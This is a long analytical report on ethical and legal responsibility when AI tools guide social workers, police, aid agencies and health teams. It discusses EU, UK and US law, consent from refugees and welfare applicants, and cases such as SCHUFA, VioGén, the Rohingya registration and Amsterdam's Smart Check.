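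Social Work England, the regulator, describes a discussion in which participants debated whether detailed guidance on AI might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own practice. If the rules specify every check, a worker could follow them all without thinking, but with no rules, each worker has to guess what a disciplinary panel will later consider careful enough.

Employers also decide how to use the time that the tools save, and making workers responsible is much fairer when they have enough time to do the job. One manager in the study wanted to see whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two, which is close to what the director did at the drop-in centre. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, says he did not want to use the time to give staff more cases, although those in his pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average.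 He requires them to edit and take ownership of every note, and has told managers to check the quality of records.

These records resemble recommendations in that a program produces a draft, a worker approves it, and the result carries the worker's name. A false note about suicidal thoughts can also prompt action as effectively as an explicit recommendation. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* notes that many of these transcription tools now also write reports or support decisions, so the difference between records and recommendations is shrinking.

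But the social worker took part in the conversation and can compare the notes with what they remember, while the worker at the drop-in centre could compare the list of names only with one rumour. It is therefore reasonable to hold workers more responsible for approving a false record than for following a bad recommendation, as long as they had time to read the record. The Ada study shows how employers and professional bodies can make the last person to approve an output responsible for all of it, but not how people would judge a worker who followed a recommendation or one who refused it.

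### Dividing responsibility in the invented case

In the invented case, each party is at fault for something different, so responsibility doesn't divide neatly into shares that add up to 100%. What each party now owes the woman depends on both their fault and what they are able to do.

| Party | At fault for | What they owe now |
|---|---|---|
| The man | The attack | To answer for it and stay away from her |
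| Director | Cutting the checks and putting nothing in their place | A full explanation to the woman, help to find somewhere safe, and proper checks |
| Developer | Overlooking a foreseeable effect of the method | A way to keep people apart, and a warning to other centres |
| Worker | Not asking her a simple question | An honest account of the rumour and the invitation |

After the man, the director bears the most blame, because the cut affected every client and the director had time to think about it. The developer comes next if nobody warned the centre about the clusters. A clear warning would shift much of that blame to the director, though the developer could still have easily prevented the problem. The worker made a real but small mistake under pressure that somebody else had created.

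Reasonable people could hold the worker more responsible. Someone who sees caring for the person in front of you as the centre of the job may think ignoring a rumour of violence is worse than making a bad budget decision. The worker knew of a specific man who might be dangerous, whereas the director knew only of a general risk. But staff at such a centre may hear a dozen rumours a week, many of them false or malicious, and a worker who acted on every one would wrong a lot of people. Asking the one-minute question would address most of this objection, but it is easier to think of after an attack than during a busy afternoon.

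People could also disagree about the director's responsibility. If the extra groups taught 50 more young people how to avoid HIV, somebody who judges decisions by their total effects might defend the cut even after the attack. That defence would be much stronger if the director had estimated the risk beforehand and kept the cheapest safeguard. Even then, the woman was harmed while other people benefited, and the centre would still owe her help.

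## Who is legally liable, and what does the law require?

To decide who is liable for the attack on the 19-year-old woman, a court would ask whether a particular law gives her a claim against a particular person or organisation, and what she has to prove. This differs from the ethical question of how to share out the blame. Much of the legal answer depends on whether the law treats the agent's output as advice or as the decision itself.

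### When advice counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Read literally, this rule never covers a field team's work, because the software's recommendations always go through a worker.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that reading. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what lay behind her score, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided who got a loan.

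The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Field teams have the same problem when a worker acts on a recommendation that only the developer understands.

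Article 22 prohibits such decisions, whether or not anyone complains, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed to them. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, including health data, and the GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child. A clinic or child-protection agency whose staff rely heavily on an agent's recommendations may therefore need a specific law that authorises this, and having a worker sign off on each recommendation won't be enough.

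### A team that nearly always agrees

The CJEU didn't set a percentage. Suppose a housing office buys scores from a company and turns down 95 of the 100 applicants with the lowest scores. If staff who had never seen the scores would have turned down 93 of them, the scores changed very little. If they would have turned down only 50, at least 45 people were refused housing because of the scores.

A high acceptance rate like VioGén's can't show which of these two situations applies, but it might still be important evidence in court. The CJEU did not ask what banks would have done without the score. LG Bayreuth, a Bavarian court, went further in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) and presumed that a score decisively influences any client who pays for it, unless someone proves otherwise. If courts applied that presumption to agents, the housing office would need evidence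 that its staff decide independently, such as a sample of cases they had judged before seeing the score.

An Austrian case gave more weight to staff's authority. The public employment service planned to assess jobseekers' prospects with a program, AMAS, but the data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, months before the national launch. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the dispute back for a fresh review, in a ruling that Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analyse alongside SCHUFA. A lower court then found AMAS lawful in September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports the court's finding that advisers kept full authority to decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers also had to explain their reasoning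 to jobseekers and record any disagreement with them.

The victory came too late, because the service had already deleted the data and, as VOL.AT reports, the project is over. So nobody knows how often advisers across the country would have departed from AMAS. An organisation with equally good rules could still lose in court if its staff followed the agent almost every time. The same Austrian Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has since repeated that the test is whether the automated result decisively guides what the third party does.

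SCHUFA and its clients were separate companies, but if an organisation runs its own agent, the main question is whether its staff really make the decisions. The GDPR also doesn't cover most police work. A separate EU directive restricts automated decisions by police, so the SCHUFA judgment would apply to VioGén only by analogy.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to make human oversight possible, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. The class depends on the system's purpose, not directly on how vulnerable the affected people are.

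| Use | High-risk? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as with VioGén | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| A public body assesses who is eligible for essential help, such as healthcare or housing support | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Software suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Yes, if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it | August 2, 2028 |
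| A charity chooses young people to train as peer leaders | Probably not | Not applicable |

It is unclear whether the list includes child-protection screening, because it covers eligibility for help and families don't apply to be investigated. An agency could argue that a tool like Allegheny's falls outside the list, even though its mistakes can be far more serious than a wrongly refused benefit.

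The duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table. Many systems on the market before those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply eventually.

Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. But Article 26 sets no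 maximum caseload, so an organisation that nearly doubled the number of patients per doctor could still claim to give enough support.

### The dispute over automation bias

Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that this puts the duty on the wrong party. Developers control the screen and the instructions, but deploying organisations control other causes, such as workload and training. The paper suggests that courts could read a matching duty for those organisations into Article 26, which doesn't mention automation bias.

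Awareness of automation bias may also achieve very little. A developer could add a paragraph about it to the manual and consider the duty done, but a warning had no detectable effect in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14 requires measures that reduce the bias, and that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to the latest research. This seems right, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

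Because the Act names only over-reliance, it could also lead a developer to design a system that makes people reject too many recommendations. The person affected suffers when a rejected recommendation was correct.

Another criticism concerns Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk. The developer judges this for itself, with no official check beforehand. A program that only reviews an assessment a person has already completed might qualify, even though a worker might abandon a sound assessment because the program disagreed. The exemption matters less for field teams because it never applies to systems that profile individuals, and a program that predicts one woman's danger or one family's needs is almost certainly doing that.

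The paper also warns that complying with the AI Act doesn't settle the Article 22 question. A trained worker with full authority to disagree may still let the score determine nearly every case.

Developers may struggle to comply if their agent runs on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The company that builds the final system has to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. This also makes the system harder for the deploying organisation to oversee. Their example is recruitment, but a company that built a care-planning agent in the same way would have the same difficulty.

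Regulators can fine organisations that break the AI Act, but the Act doesn't provide compensation for the person harmed.

### Compensation for a defective product

An injured person in the EU may be able to get compensation under the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it makes clear that software is a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and that one caused the other, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

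Proving this about an agent could be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The AI Act's delay weakens the presumption based on safety rules, because a developer can't break duties for high-risk systems that don't yet apply.

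If the drop-in centre were in an EU country and had bought its agent after the directive took effect, the woman's physical injuries would count as damage, and so would a medically recognised psychological injury. She could argue that a program is unsafe if it brings together people from separate circles of friends and gives staff no way to keep two of them apart. The developer would reply that the man caused the injury, or that the centre should have checked the list. The worker's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed her, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when somebody else also contributed. She would still have to persuade the court that the missing feature was a defect and helped to cause the attack.

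The directive offers much less protection to people whom an agent passes over. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination, breach of privacy or financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim. A family that loses its place in a housing queue would normally have no claim under it. The directive also does not make an organisation liable for using a sound product carelessly. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it may not cover a program that a government builds for its own police.

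It is also unclear whether product liability covers wrong advice. In 2021, under the old directive, the CJEU considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue the same about an agent's wrong recommendation. That argument looks weaker because the software itself is now the product and its purpose is to recommend actions, but courts have yet to settle the point.

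The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over careless use of AI. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The loss of the proposal matters less to field teams than it seems, because its preamble excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person then assessed the situation and acted. The stated reason was that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human mistake. But it is harder than the preamble suggests to establish why an agent made a recommendation and whether the worker could have known it was wrong. People who want to sue a deploying organisation for negligence must currently usually rely on each country's ordinary law.

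### The United Kingdom

SCHUFA does not bind British courts, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Organisations can now make such decisions more freely, as long as they tell people and let them object and ask for a human to step in. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter limits. The Act doesn't specify how much a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful, so it is unclear whether a social worker who approves a plan after two minutes meets the standard.

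The government published its first AI guidance for the whole of English social care on November 20, 2026. Weeks earlier, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) had reported a charity's call for more support for care providers. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes the guidance as non-statutory and intended mainly for local authorities. A council doesn't break the law simply by ignoring it, though a court might consider it when deciding what a careful council would have done. Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI.

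The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published two months earlier for care providers, is more specific. It says that if AI helps to write a care plan, a member of staff must check the plan for accuracy. It also warns that there is little evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans.

Checking may be harder if staff spend less time with the person. The Department of Health and Social Care praises a pilot in Swindon where an AI tool cut the average time to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half, and the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The Care Act 2014 requires councils to involve the adult in the assessment, and a shorter conversation could make that involvement harder to demonstrate.

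People who seek compensation from a public body often face a different obstacle, which is that the body may not have owed them a duty of care. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman had telephoned the police about threats from a former partner. The first force graded the call as needing an immediate response, but passed a shorter account to a second force, which gave it lower priority. The former partner killed her before officers arrived. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed her no duty of care in negligence, although a human rights claim about their failure to protect her life could go ahead. A family whose relative died after software produced the lower grade would probably meet the same obstacle in negligence. Their human rights claim would depend on whether the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to the relative's life.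 The court would consider the low grade alongside everything else the officers had heard.

### The United States

In the United States, injury claims mostly depend on state negligence law. The claimant must show that someone owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and caused their injury. Courts compare a clinician with other competent clinicians, so whether the clinician followed a program's recommendation doesn't by itself determine negligence. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a patient can often sue the employer as well as the clinician.

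States generally allow only licensed professionals to diagnose and prescribe. An outreach worker can ask ScopeAI's questions, but the clinician who approves the prescription is responsible for it and could lose their licence.

Since 2016, federal law on medical devices has exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that guides an unlicensed worker fits that exemption less easily.

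Qualified immunity protects public officials from paying damages for violating a person's federal rights unless the right was clearly established at the time. With new software, there may be no earlier case similar enough to establish it. Cities and counties don't have this immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. A county would therefore be easier to sue if it ordered staff to follow the agent's recommendations than if it left them some discretion, even if they seldom used it.

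Vulnerable people may have no federal right to protection. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his young son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not generally require the state to protect the boy from his father. The same rule would make it hard to bring a constitutional claim for a child whom a county left at home because of a low risk score.

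*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in 2023, touches on when software's advice becomes a decision. Families of older patients alleged that the insurer used a program, nH Predict, to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay, and that staff had to keep the length of that care within 1% of the program's prediction. The company replied that the program was only a guide. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed, because the insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. An organisation that promises that its staff will make decisions may therefore have to prove that they did.

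### People in camps

Refugees and displaced people often depend on United Nations agencies, which they usually can't sue. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it. If a UN agency's software wrongly removes a family from a food list, a local court normally can't hear the family's case against the agency, whatever national law requires.

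The immunity is justified because it stops a hostile government from using its courts to obstruct aid or seize the agency's money. In return, the convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims, but claimants may be unable to enforce this obligation. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and thousands of people died, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. In 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity even though the victims argued that it had broken its promise to provide another way to settle claims. The UN later apologised and announced a support programme, but did not accept legal liability.

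A family in a camp can complain to the agency, ask for an internal investigation, or ask the UN to waive its immunity, but the organisation they are complaining about controls much of that process. They might instead sue a charity that runs the distribution or the company that supplied the software, since neither normally shares the UN's immunity. They would need a lawyer, a court willing to hear the case, and evidence that the agency might refuse to release. Agencies may follow voluntary humanitarian standards, but courts don't enforce them.

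### What professional codes ask of the worker

The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC), which regulates care workers and social workers in Scotland, tells them in *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026): "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." They must check recommendations before acting, be prepared to identify and challenge bias, and never use AI as their only source of information when supporting someone. They should also report inaccuracies to their manager straight away.

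The British Association of Social Workers takes much the same view. Luke Geoghegan, its head of policy, told Community Care that social workers would come across AI when searching online for resources, even if their employer had not introduced it. Holding workers personally responsible makes good sense when they chose the tool themselves and their manager may not know about it, but less sense when an employer chooses the agent, sets the caseload and expects staff to keep up.

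The law mostly puts the burden on parties other than the worker. The AI Act regulates the developer and the deploying organisation, product liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, and the employer usually pays for an employee's negligence. This is compatible with the professional codes, because a regulator can discipline a worker while an employer pays the compensation. But a worker may already have a professional duty to check every recommendation, while the EU employer's duty to support that checking won't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and the English guidance isn't binding.

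The SSSC also has a code for employers, but its disciplinary process applies to individual workers. A social worker who lacks time to check an agent's recommendations would therefore be wise to tell their manager in writing. If a bad recommendation later harms someone, that message could help the worker at a disciplinary hearing and help the injured person show that the employer knew about the problem.

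## Can the people affected know, refuse and object?

The people a field team visits have fewer ways to protect themselves than a social worker, who can at least write to a manager if there is no time to check an agent's recommendations. They can reasonably claim a right to know that software shaped what the team did, to refuse, and to contest the result, but all three are harder for someone who needs the service.

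### Knowing that software was involved

Before they answer any questions, people need to hear, in a language they understand, that a program is helping to decide, what information it uses, who else will see that information, and what the team may do as a result. Few would want to see the formula itself. People the agent passes over never have this conversation, so a public notice may be their only way to find out.

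Whether staff must ask permission can depend on whether a project counts as research. The Working Group on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data and Analytics (2024) considered programs that use clinicians' notes or phone data to predict who may have HIV or may stop treatment. It recommends that such research have an ethics review and informed consent, and that researchers tell people about any risk score they will attach to their records. But ordinary health programs usually collect such data from whole populations without consent or a way to opt out. Patients could therefore lose the right to be asked when a successful trial becomes a routine service.

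Some organisations tell people. Spanish police must now give a woman her VioGén grade and the main indicators behind it. Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher who used to investigate child abuse reports, wants the same for anyone an algorithm flags in a family violence case (Iowa Now, *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues*, 2026). Her proposal is a framework, and nobody has yet tested whether such explanations help people challenge mistakes.

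### Refusing when you need the help

People can validly consent to something because they badly need it, as a patient with appendicitis does when agreeing to an operation. The problem arises when an organisation gives people something they need only if they accept something they would otherwise refuse, although it could provide the help without that condition. For example, a shelter might give beds only to people who answer an agent's questions, even though staff could assign the beds themselves.

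People also act on what they believe will happen if they refuse, whatever the official policy. In the best-documented case, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees from Myanmar in 2018. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also used the data to ask Myanmar which refugees it would accept back. A software agent that allocated aid would need much the same data, though no agent made recommendations in this case.

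For *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one reported that staff had told them to register for a card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The other man was asked whether he agreed to the sharing, but he thought he would lose the card if he said no. Staff gave refugees a printed receipt with a box recording whether they agreed, but it was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of those three noticed on his way home that somebody had ticked "yes" without asking him.

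UNHCR denies this account. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says staff asked about Myanmar separately, confirmed each family's consent at least twice, and explained in the refugees' own languages that anyone who refused would get the same help.

Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch accepted that it was hard to generalise from a sample of twenty-four people, Malay Mail (2021) reported. But she found it hard to imagine that everyone had agreed, since Bangladesh had sent Myanmar data on at least 830,000 people. UNHCR put the number of refugees in the country at about 880,000, so the lists covered roughly 94% of them. Like VioGén's 95%, that figure is ambiguous, because both people who longed to go home and people who were afraid of losing their food would have agreed. Some of the names also went to Myanmar before 2019, when Bangladesh began to use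 data from the joint registration. UNHCR could clear up part of this by publishing how many families refused.

Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument, based on UNHCR's own handbook rather than the interviews. The handbook warns staff never to link registration for aid directly with registration for voluntary return, because refugees may think they have to sign up for one to get the other. UNHCR replies that the rule covers registering to return, and that Bangladesh was only checking who was eligible. But a refugee at the desk would feel the same pressure either way. Staff could have reduced it by handing over the cards first and asking about Myanmar some weeks later.

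### Data collected for help and used for control

Myanmar reportedly agreed to take back about 42,000 of the people on the lists. Human Rights Watch spoke to 21 of them, all of whom had gone into hiding in other camps. As of June 2021, when Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return. The known harm is therefore that people who had already fled once were frightened into hiding, which is serious in itself.

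The terms have since become stricter. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, written after January 2025, warns refugees in Bangladesh that they may be deregistered and lose protection and aid if they refuse to let the agencies process their data. A new database will let more government bodies see the data, including the election commission and the passport department. UNHCR says that it will share no new kinds of data, that the change will help refugees get legal SIM cards, and that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar.

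If a family can lose its food by refusing, nobody should describe its acceptance as consent. The family's safety then depends on limits on who may use the data and for what. In this case, the main limit is a promise between a government and a UN agency, which refugees have little power to enforce.

A similar dispute began in the United States in June 2025, when the federal health department gave immigration authorities personal data about people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The department said the transfer was lawful and would keep benefits for those entitled to them. In July the government also agreed to let immigration officers use the data to locate people. A federal judge blocked this in August for the states that had sued. In December he ruled that officers could use basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but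 kept the block on medical information.

Medicaid also pays for ScopeAI's street medicine in California. A homeless immigrant who has heard about the dispute may well avoid the outreach worker, which would make even an excellent treatment plan useless. The Working Group on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data and Analytics likewise worries that patients may stop telling clinicians about violence at home or suicidal thoughts if they think a program will read the clinicians' notes.

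The surest way to prevent misuse of sensitive data is not to hold it. ARMMAN leaves caste and religion out of its files, so nobody can use them to target a religious minority, but this also makes it harder to check the agent for bias.

### Friends who never agreed to be mapped

Because CHANGE relied on participants to name their friends, a young person who had never spoken to the researchers could still be in their files.

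Someone hiding from a violent former partner can be found through a list of their friends. The danger is greater when the list records sexual relationships, as in the newer programs that recommend whom to test for HIV. The program that works out which person a survey respondent meant also makes it harder for people to stay anonymous behind a common first name. Aid agencies also collect data about people's relationships. The Rohingya registration recorded details of relatives overseas, who were not present to agree or object.

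In a related case, a father objected when a study of twins sent his daughter a questionnaire that asked about his health. In 2000, US regulators criticised Virginia Commonwealth University because its ethics board had not considered whether the relatives were research subjects too. American rules let an ethics board waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable, so the friends in a network survey don't automatically have a veto.

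Asking every friend for permission first is difficult because staff need a name before they can ask. Health workers who trace the partners of people with HIV have the same problem, but they have a good reason to go ahead, because the partner may learn of an infection in time to treat it. A friend named in a peer-leader survey gains much less, since the map at most slightly improves the chance that someone will talk to them about condoms.

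That small benefit can justify only a small intrusion. Staff could replace names with codes as soon as the names are matched, delete links to anyone who doesn't join the programme, and never record why two people know each other. Deleting the links would make the plan slightly worse, particularly for isolated young people whose only friends stay away from the centre. But an agency that keeps them is using people who get nothing in return and don't know they are helping.

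### When the visit is an inspection

The teams discussed so far mostly offer people help. Police officers, child-protection workers and welfare inspectors can also impose measures on people, and when they do, being on the agent's list is bad for the person listed.

Rotterdam used an algorithm to rank welfare recipients so that staff could choose whom to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the ranking took account of people's clothing and fluency in Dutch and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city eventually suspended it.

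Amsterdam tried to improve its checks on welfare applications with a program called Smart Check. It was meant to take over the first selection from caseworkers, who read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit without warning. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, acknowledged that the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases. An investigation can also delay payments.

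The cost of such a false alarm affects how sure an agent should be before it recommends a visit. Let p be the chance that the person has the problem the team is looking for, b the benefit of a visit if they do, and c the cost of a visit if they don't. A visit does more good than harm on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

The next table sets b at 10 and uses invented costs.

| Kind of visit | Cost if there is no problem | Worth making if the chance of a problem is above |
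|---|---|---|
| A phone call offering help | 1 | 9% |
| An inspection | 10 | 50% |
| An inspection that delays the rent money | 30 | 75% |

If an agent estimates a 30% chance that someone has a problem, that is enough to justify a call offering help, but not a visit from an inspector. An organisation that starts using a list of people who need support to decide whom to inspect should therefore set a much higher threshold, even though the scores are the same.

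The formula also leaves out who bears the burden of an unnecessary action and who stands to benefit. A woman who gets an unnecessary call from ARMMAN loses a few minutes, and she could have gained something herself. An unnecessary inspection burdens the applicant, while the city gets most of the benefit. But Amsterdam projected that, besides saving €2.4 million a year, Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection, because staff would catch mistakes before anyone had to pay money back.

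Amsterdam wanted the rate of wrongful investigations to be similar across groups. Its first model, tested in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Developers changed the weights of past cases in the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. But the correction didn't hold up in the pilot, which used live applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained, including one against women. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model was no more effective than the caseworkers, and that the city shelved it in autumn 2024.

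Even with perfect equality between groups, many innocent people would have been investigated. The city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose the agent flags 100 of 1,000 applications, including all 30 fraudulent ones. The other 70 applicants have done nothing dishonest, though some may have made mistakes worth correcting.

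Applicants have little real freedom to refuse, because the city is unlikely to start paying someone who won't show their bank records. In a single visit, child-protection workers may both offer a family childcare and collect evidence for removing a child. Conrad worries that an agent could treat public assistance or unstable housing as a sign of danger, so that families come under more scrutiny because they are poor. Conrad would rather use the same data to find out where housing and childcare are lacking. That is a good use of it, as long as the staff who bring the help aren't also expected to report what they see.

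### Contesting the result

To contest a result, a person has to know the reasons for it and reach someone who can change it before it causes harm. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a Dutch single mother on welfare, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office had secretly recorded a male friend's visits. The office cut her benefits because it suspected he was supporting the family. Grumböck went to court and won.

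Grumböck at least knew what the accusation was and could explain the visits. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including how many addresses they had on file. An applicant could correct a wrong number, but would struggle to prove that moving house often has nothing to do with honesty. Amsterdam had chosen a type of model whose predictions staff would be able to explain, but this would have helped applicants more with correcting errors than with disputing whether a characteristic was relevant.

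Individual complaints can also fail to reveal bias against a group, which shows up only when somebody compares a large number of cases. In a later Dutch scandal, the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Many fell into debt, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. A parent could know that the accusation was false but could not tell that most of the other accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

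In Amsterdam, journalists exposed bias in the city's models without seeing applicants' data. The city gave them the models and documents they asked for, but data protection law prevented it from sharing the applicants' data. The journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned only the totals to protect applicants' privacy. The tests depended on the city's willingness to cooperate, and no applicant could have demanded them.

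People affected can object earlier, while the developers are still designing the agent. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its 15-member Participation Council in autumn 2021. The Pulitzer Center credits the council with getting the city to use fewer variables and remove some that could introduce bias, such as age. After six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, but the city carried on.

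Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. His concern about vetoes is reasonable, since a council could block a program that would have sent fewer inspectors to innocent people, and leave everyone with biased caseworkers. In this case, though, the city spent two more years on a program that turned out no better than the city's staff. The council had objected on grounds of rights and proportion and had not predicted that result, but Amsterdam would have lost nothing by listening to it.

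The HIV working group would let communities help design a programme and help decide whether to end it, a power the Participation Council lacked.

### Are poor people being used to test software?

Leah Goodridge and Oni Blackstock's objection to trying out AI on homeless patients is part of an older argument about aid. In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) accept that all humanitarian work is uncertain, but object to adding an untested method to an unstable place. In an emergency, people feel that something must be done, so they consider the harm of doing nothing and forget to ask whether the new method works. In *Humanitarian Experimentation* (2018), Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald more bluntly describe humanitarian innovation as often "human experimentation without accountability".

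Sandvik and colleagues discuss the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where aid organisations campaigned for access to mobile phone records, hoping to trace who had been in contact with infected people. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, and the records show only roughly where a phone has been, so they can't show whether two people touched. Sandvik and colleagues consider the loss of privacy less serious than the waste of money and attention during an epidemic.

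Companies tested delivery drones in African countries, where there was less air traffic and lighter regulation. The founder of one company, Zipline, expected that showing the drones were safe there would speed up their adoption in the United States. People in Malawi or Rwanda may have gained from quicker deliveries, but they also bore the risks of tests that made the drones easier to sell elsewhere.

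The counterargument is that withholding a useful tool also harms people. LAist reports that nearly half of homeless Californians in one survey described their health as poor or fair, about four times the rate among Americans generally. Akido plans to bring ScopeAI to four Bay Area centres for women and girls who are or have been incarcerated. The centres now offer only health education but expect to provide medical care with the program, and waiting for perfect evidence would delay that care.

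The critics are right if a developer could have tested the tool safely first but didn't, if the people who bear the risk are unlikely to share the benefit, or if nobody is counting the harm. The supporters are right if no other help is likely to arrive soon, earlier tests give real grounds for hope, people can say no without losing anything they already had, and somebody is measuring the results and is prepared to stop.

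By this standard, whether a program is acceptable can depend on where it is used. A woman at one of the four centres who declines ScopeAI still has the health education she had before. Akido's street patients in Los Angeles and Kern counties already had doctors, but each doctor now has many more patients, so the street patients could lose something whether or not they agree. A program that has worked well also still needs testing. Stella Tran, the health fund researcher, warns that a program that diagnoses patients accurately in Los Angeles may do worse in the Bay Area.

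### Software that answers for refugees

An agency may be tempted to consult a program when asking people what they need is slow or dangerous. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, describes Ask Amina, an on-screen character that answers questions as a refugee in Chad's Metche camp might. A software agent collects surveys, reports, local news and folklore about people like her, and a language model uses them to reply. Albrecht suggests aid workers could use such answers to assess needs during an epidemic, or to make a quick case to donors about whom to help first.

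Albrecht tested the program on 20 questions from four real surveys that it had not seen, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the refugees' most common answer. The program got 16 right, or 80%. With so few questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The test was also easier than it sounds. Three of the questions were about relying on food aid, and two asked whether most of the refugees were women and children. When asked which of four dangers it had met on the journey, the program named three, and Albrecht counted that as correct.

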